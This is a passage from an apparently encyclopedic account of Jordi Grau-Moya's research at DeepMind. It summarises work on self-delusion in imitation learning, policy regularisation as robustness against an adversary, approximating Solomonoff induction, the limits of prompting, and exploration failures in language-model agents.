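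3. The expert reveals what it would have done, and the model incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that action.
4. The trainer discards the expert's answer, so only the model's own action enters the history.
5. The model predicts what it will observe next and incurs a loss in the same way, based on what actually happens.

Step 3 is counterfactual teaching because nobody carries out the expert's action. The model chose all the actions in the history without knowing the hidden facts, so they carry no information about those facts, and the model learns not to treat them as evidence. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model, once fully trained, predicts as if its past actions were interventions. In DAgger, an older method, an expert also corrects a student while it acts, but to prepare the student for situations that the expert's own demonstrations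 don't cover.

Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. If the expert opened box 2 in a record but the model picks box 1, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a record that starts with box 1 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place when the expert made that one. Adding more records doesn't help either, since the expert's knowledge shaped all of them. Trainers need assumptions about what is hidden, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues said that building these into meta-learning was an open problem.

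*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) later proved that recordings can be enough in theory if the hidden facts stay the same throughout each recording and the task keeps returning to the same states. The proof requires infinitely many recordings of infinite length. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats self-delusion as part of a wider family of errors. In one of them, an imitating driver brakes whenever the dashboard brake light is on, because in the recordings a road hazard caused both the light and the braking.

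Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, offer a practical method that distinguishes facts only the expert knew from noise that even the expert didn't know about. In their example, an airline's pricing experts know about seasonal demand but can't foresee changes in operating costs, which also affect ticket prices. The method assumes that the noise simply adds to the expert's action and that its influence ends after a known number of steps. Anything recorded before that window is unrelated to the current noise, so the imitator can use it to work out what the expert intended. In tests with 40 training recordings of 500 steps each, their method came closest to the expert in a simulated ticket market and on three simulated robots, while plain imitation did little better than random pricing in the ticket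 market. The advantage shrank as they made the noise last longer. They warn that users generally can't verify how long the noise lasts, and that the method doesn't suit fields such as healthcare, where hidden factors rarely just add to the action.

### Tests on trained models

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested self-delusion directly with a padlock game. The lock has 15 switches. Ten digits of the code are always the same and five change from game to game. They trained a small sequence model on games played by experts who knew the code and never set a switch wrongly. The model learned the ten fixed digits, and it learned to predict that the lock would open once someone had set the last five switches. When it played alone and had to guess those five, it still predicted success.

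Douglas and colleagues measured the delusion as the relative entropy between the model's predictions about the lock and the true probabilities. It fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after they trained the model further on its own games, with failures labelled. The share of games in which the model found the code hardly changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, so the extra training mainly corrected the model's expectations. Unlike counterfactual teaching, the extra training needed no further help from an expert. They argue that the usual training of chatbots on their own output should reduce self-delusion in the same way, but they left tests on full-scale language models to future work.

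The evidence from large models is indirect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models make more mistakes on long tasks when their input includes their own earlier mistakes, an effect called self-conditioning. Telling a model to check its own work reduced the effect only partly. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on older ones. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning occurs regardless of a model's size but disappears when the model reasons before it answers.

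This resembles self-delusion, because the model's own output distorts what it does next. But the tasks consisted of looking up words and adding numbers, so no expert had information that the model lacked. One possible explanation is that text with mistakes usually comes from careless writers, so a model that has made mistakes predicts more of them. The confounder would then be the writer's care, though self-conditioning alone doesn't show this.

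Theorists disagree about whether an ideal agent should learn from its own actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, that treats its own actions as data. Hutter also co-wrote *Shaking the foundations*. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this agent can fail to learn even an environment that repeats each action back to it. In the proof, however, an adversary picks the actions, and the agent might never choose such a sequence itself. The agent can also learn any deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

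By contrast, the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) are designed to update on their own actions. Other agents in their world try to predict them, so their model of that world has to include themselves. This is compatible with the box example, where the model's random guess and the position of the prize had no common cause.

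## Risk, prediction and language-model agents at DeepMind, and his present post

Alongside the causal studies, Grau-Moya and the Safety Analysis team returned to the formula from his doctorate, which uses relative entropy to penalize an agent for departing from its prior policy. He had used the penalty at PROWLER.io to adjust how well an agent plays, and the DeepMind team now studied what it protects an agent against. From about 2023, most of his papers were about sequence models instead.

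### The penalty as an opponent

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that an agent with this penalty acts as if an opponent were about to change its rewards. Grau-Moya is the third of seven authors. The opponent can cut the reward of each action a by an amount c(a), which is negative if it raises the reward, as long as

Σ ρ(a) exp(αc(a)) ≤ 1,

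where ρ is the prior policy and α the resource parameter. With a uniform prior and two actions, the opponent can cut one reward only if it raises the other by more.

Against a policy π, its most damaging choice is c(a) = (1/α) log(π(a)/ρ(a)). It cuts the rewards of actions that the agent takes more often than the prior would, and raises the others. On average the agent then loses

Σ π(a)c(a) = (1/α) × relative entropy of π from ρ,

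which is exactly the penalty. So an agent that maximises reward minus penalty is also maximising the reward it can be sure of against this opponent.

Suppose two actions have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, the prior is uniform and α = 1. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.57. The opponent's worst reply cuts the first reward by 0.14 and raises the second by 0.16, so both end up at 0.96 and the agent gains nothing by switching. If the agent always took the first action, the opponent could raise the unused reward without limit and cut the other by up to 0.69, leaving the agent with 0.41. At α = 10 the opponent is weaker, so the agent takes the first action with probability 0.95, and the worst reply leaves both rewards at 1.04.

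Earlier work by Eysenbach and Levine had suggested that a stronger penalty might make an agent less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues get the opposite result by measuring the penalty as relative entropy instead of plain entropy. But their guarantee covers only the reward changes the opponent is allowed to make, which don't include lowering one reward while the other stays the same. A stronger penalty also lowers the reward the agent can be sure of.

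Two other papers from this period deal with risk and ambiguity. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang et al., 2021), on which Grau-Moya is the second of seven authors, gives a rule for learning risk-adjusted values directly from experience. Under this rule, a cautious agent changes its estimate more after a disappointment than after an equally large pleasant surprise. The rule is exact when outcomes follow a bell curve, but its estimates were biased in a test with evenly spread outcomes.

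In *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues make agents sensitive to risk by biasing outcomes during training for or against the agent's own expectations. For ambiguity, they train several agents separately, treat disagreement among them as a sign of an unfamiliar situation, and let another agent learn whether caution or boldness works better there. The paper has fourteen authors, and the first three, including Grau-Moya, contributed equally.

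### Universal prediction

Grau-Moya's best-known work on sequence models concerns Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It works for any sequence that a computer program could generate. It weights every possible program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. After each symbol, it discards the programs whose output was wrong and predicts the next symbol by combining the outputs of the rest according to their weights.

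If a program of N bits generates the sequence, the method makes no more than about N mistakes, however long the sequence is, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight and the true program's weight is never eliminated. No computer can run the method in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will run forever without printing anything more.

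Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, train neural networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya is the first of eleven authors, four of whom contributed equally. The researchers feed random bits to a simple simulated computer as its program, run it for a limited number of steps, and train a network to predict each symbol of the output from those before it. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so short programs turn up more often and nobody has to set the programs' weights.

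They prove that a perfectly trained network with enough capacity and data would converge to Solomonoff's predictor as the limits on program length, running time and output are lifted. They call the assumptions about capacity and training unrealistic. They also prove that the programs need not be sampled uniformly, which let them increase the yield of interesting programs 137-fold.

Larger networks did better in the experiments. In one test, each symbol in a sequence depended on a varying number of earlier ones. Large Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, matched the best possible predictor on this test. So did large LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one step at a time. Large Transformers trained on program output also did well on other tasks.

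Real networks are never perfectly trained, and in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) examine how much this affects their predictions. Suppose an opening sequence has a probability of one in a million in training but always occurs in one rare task. A network could predict perfectly up to the end of that opening and then guess the next 10,000 binary symbols at random. This would add at most 0.01 bits to its average training loss, but in the rare task it would get about half of those symbols wrong. Li and Teng prove that errors of this kind can grow in proportion to the rarity of the task. However, when tasks are weighted by how often they appear in training, the average extra error is never larger than the extra training loss.

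The proof shows that such a network could exist, but not that ordinary training produces one. Li and Teng propose giving important but rare tasks a fixed share of the training data, because the guarantee then depends on that share and no longer on how rare the tasks were. They see this as support for mixing program-generated data with real data, as Grau-Moya and colleagues had suggested.

A more basic objection is that Solomonoff's method may be the wrong ideal. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a chapter that questions the method's value for machine learning, points to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's earlier finding that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, one can write a program that always outputs the opposite of what it predicts. That program has to contain a copy of the predictor, so for a large network it would be enormous. The objection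 therefore counts against calling a trained network universal, but not against training one on the output of short programs.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal learner for such data when the computer that generated it is also unknown. Like Solomonoff's ideal learner, this one is not computable, and by the paper's own account, any suggestions it offers may be just as impractical.

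Grau-Moya returned to the subject as second of five authors on a review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026). Its main argument is that a model trained to predict text from many sources also learns to compress it. A symbol that the model predicts with probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction gives better compression. To predict well, the model has to find the regularities that allow a short description, and the review argues that this explains how it can adapt to a new task from the text it is given.

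### What a prompt can do

This view also applies to prompting. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), including Grau-Moya as one of six authors, work out when a prompt alone can make a trained model perform a task as well as possible.

A fully trained model behaves as if it had a belief about which of its training tasks it is facing, and a prompt is evidence that changes that belief. A long enough prompt can therefore steer the model to any single task from its training. A prompt generally can't make the model behave ideally for a mixture of several tasks, because evidence tends to narrow the belief to one of them. A prompt also can't teach the model a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in its training.

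Genewein and colleagues tested this on coin flips, for which the best predictions are known exactly. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips, with each sequence produced by a single coin with a random bias. After h heads in n flips, the best estimate of the chance of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. A prompt of three tails brings the model's estimate of the probability of heads to 0.20, but a single head then raises it to 0.33. A prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads also brings the estimate to 0.20, but another head then raises it only to 0.21. With a long enough prompt, the model predicts this coin almost perfectly.

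Now suppose the target is one of two coins, picked at random, where one lands heads 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. The best predictor starts by giving heads a probability of 0.50 and moves close to 0.20 or 0.80 within a few flips. No prompt can produce this behaviour. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails makes the model more confident that the coin is fair, and an unequal one makes it favour one coin before the flips begin. Changing the network's weights can solve the problem.

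They also tried "soft" prompts, which replace real symbols with lists of numbers that an optimiser adjusts. With a soft prompt of length six, the networks predicted the single coin almost perfectly, and better than with any sequence of six real flips. Soft prompts even produced good predictions from untrained networks, especially Transformers, but they too failed on the pair of coins.

The networks were tiny, and the theory is harder to apply to a large language model because nobody can say exactly which tasks its training data covered. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Petrov and colleagues with a similar finding, that tuned prompts could bring out skills a model already had but couldn't teach it new ones.

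### Language models that explore too little

A model that predicts well can still make poor decisions. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), on which Grau-Moya is the third of five authors, studies why language models do badly at simple decision tasks. The team tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, mostly on bandits, the slot machines with several levers also used in the work on self-delusion. The models received a written record of their earlier choices and rewards, reasoned in words and then chose a lever.

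They found three failures:

- **Greediness.** The models settled too early on the best lever they had found so far. With ten levers and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the levers and the two larger ones 65 per cent. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25 per cent.
- **Frequency bias.** The smallest model tended to repeat whichever choice was most common in the record, even if it paid badly. When the record contained many repetitions, it did so 96 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for the largest model.
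- **The knowing-doing gap.** Models often worked out the right choice and then made a different one.

To measure the gap, Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to apply UCB, a standard algorithm that scores each lever by its average reward plus a bonus for levers it has rarely tried. The model identified the right lever in 87 per cent of its calculations. Even then, it chose the best of the levers it had already tried 58 per cent of the time and the right one only 21 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 64 per cent.)

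The main remedy was reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning. A model writes out its reasoning and a choice, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce reasoning that leads to high rewards. It loses 5 points for an answer without a valid choice. The training also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, again measured by relative entropy, so the original model has the same role as the prior policy in Grau-Moya's doctoral work.

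The table shows the effect on the smallest model. In noughts and crosses, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levers tried, out of ten | 40% | about 52% |
| Most frequent choice repeated, after 0 to 10 repetitions | 70% | 35% |
| Average score against a random player | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Average score against a near-perfect search program | −0.95 | 0.00 |

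The model still explored too little and tended to copy choices that appeared often in the record. Giving it an extra point during training for each new lever it tried raised the share of levers it tried to about 70 per cent. In noughts and crosses, it needed a list of legal moves to do well.

Two further results suggest that the models' main weakness is gathering information. Without extra training, the largest model did almost as well as UCB when Schmied and colleagues made it try every lever once at the start. The smallest model also came close to UCB after training on 32,000 recorded runs of UCB. UCB uses only the choices and rewards in the record, so there was no hidden expert knowledge to cause self-delusion.

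The percentages describe small and medium-sized models from 2024 and can't be applied to the much stronger models of late 2026. Schmied and colleagues expected larger models to show similar failures but didn't test any. They also note that 50 rounds are too few for a fair test with 20 levers.

Another way to get better decisions is to have a language model describe the problem and leave the planning to a conventional program. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), which Grau-Moya co-wrote, does this for board and card games. A language model reads the rules and some recorded games, then writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, works out the result of each move and detects when the game is over. A search algorithm uses the program to look ahead and choose a move. For games with hidden cards or pieces, the language model also writes code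 to estimate what the player can't see.

They tested the method on ten games, four of which they had invented so that the model couldn't have seen them in training. In nine of the ten, it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, which chose its moves directly. The method depends on the generated program being correct, but people can inspect and test a program more easily than a model's implicit knowledge of the rules.

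### Present post

Grau-Moya is a Research Scientist at Google DeepMind in London. He says he studies the basic mechanisms for analysing and creating safe AI agents, using reinforcement learning, causality, information theory and statistical mechanics. The most recent evidence of his post is the 2026 review by Genewein and colleagues, which lists Google DeepMind as the affiliation of both Grau-Moya and Genewein. The journal *Entropy* received the review on 27 March and published it on 27 May.
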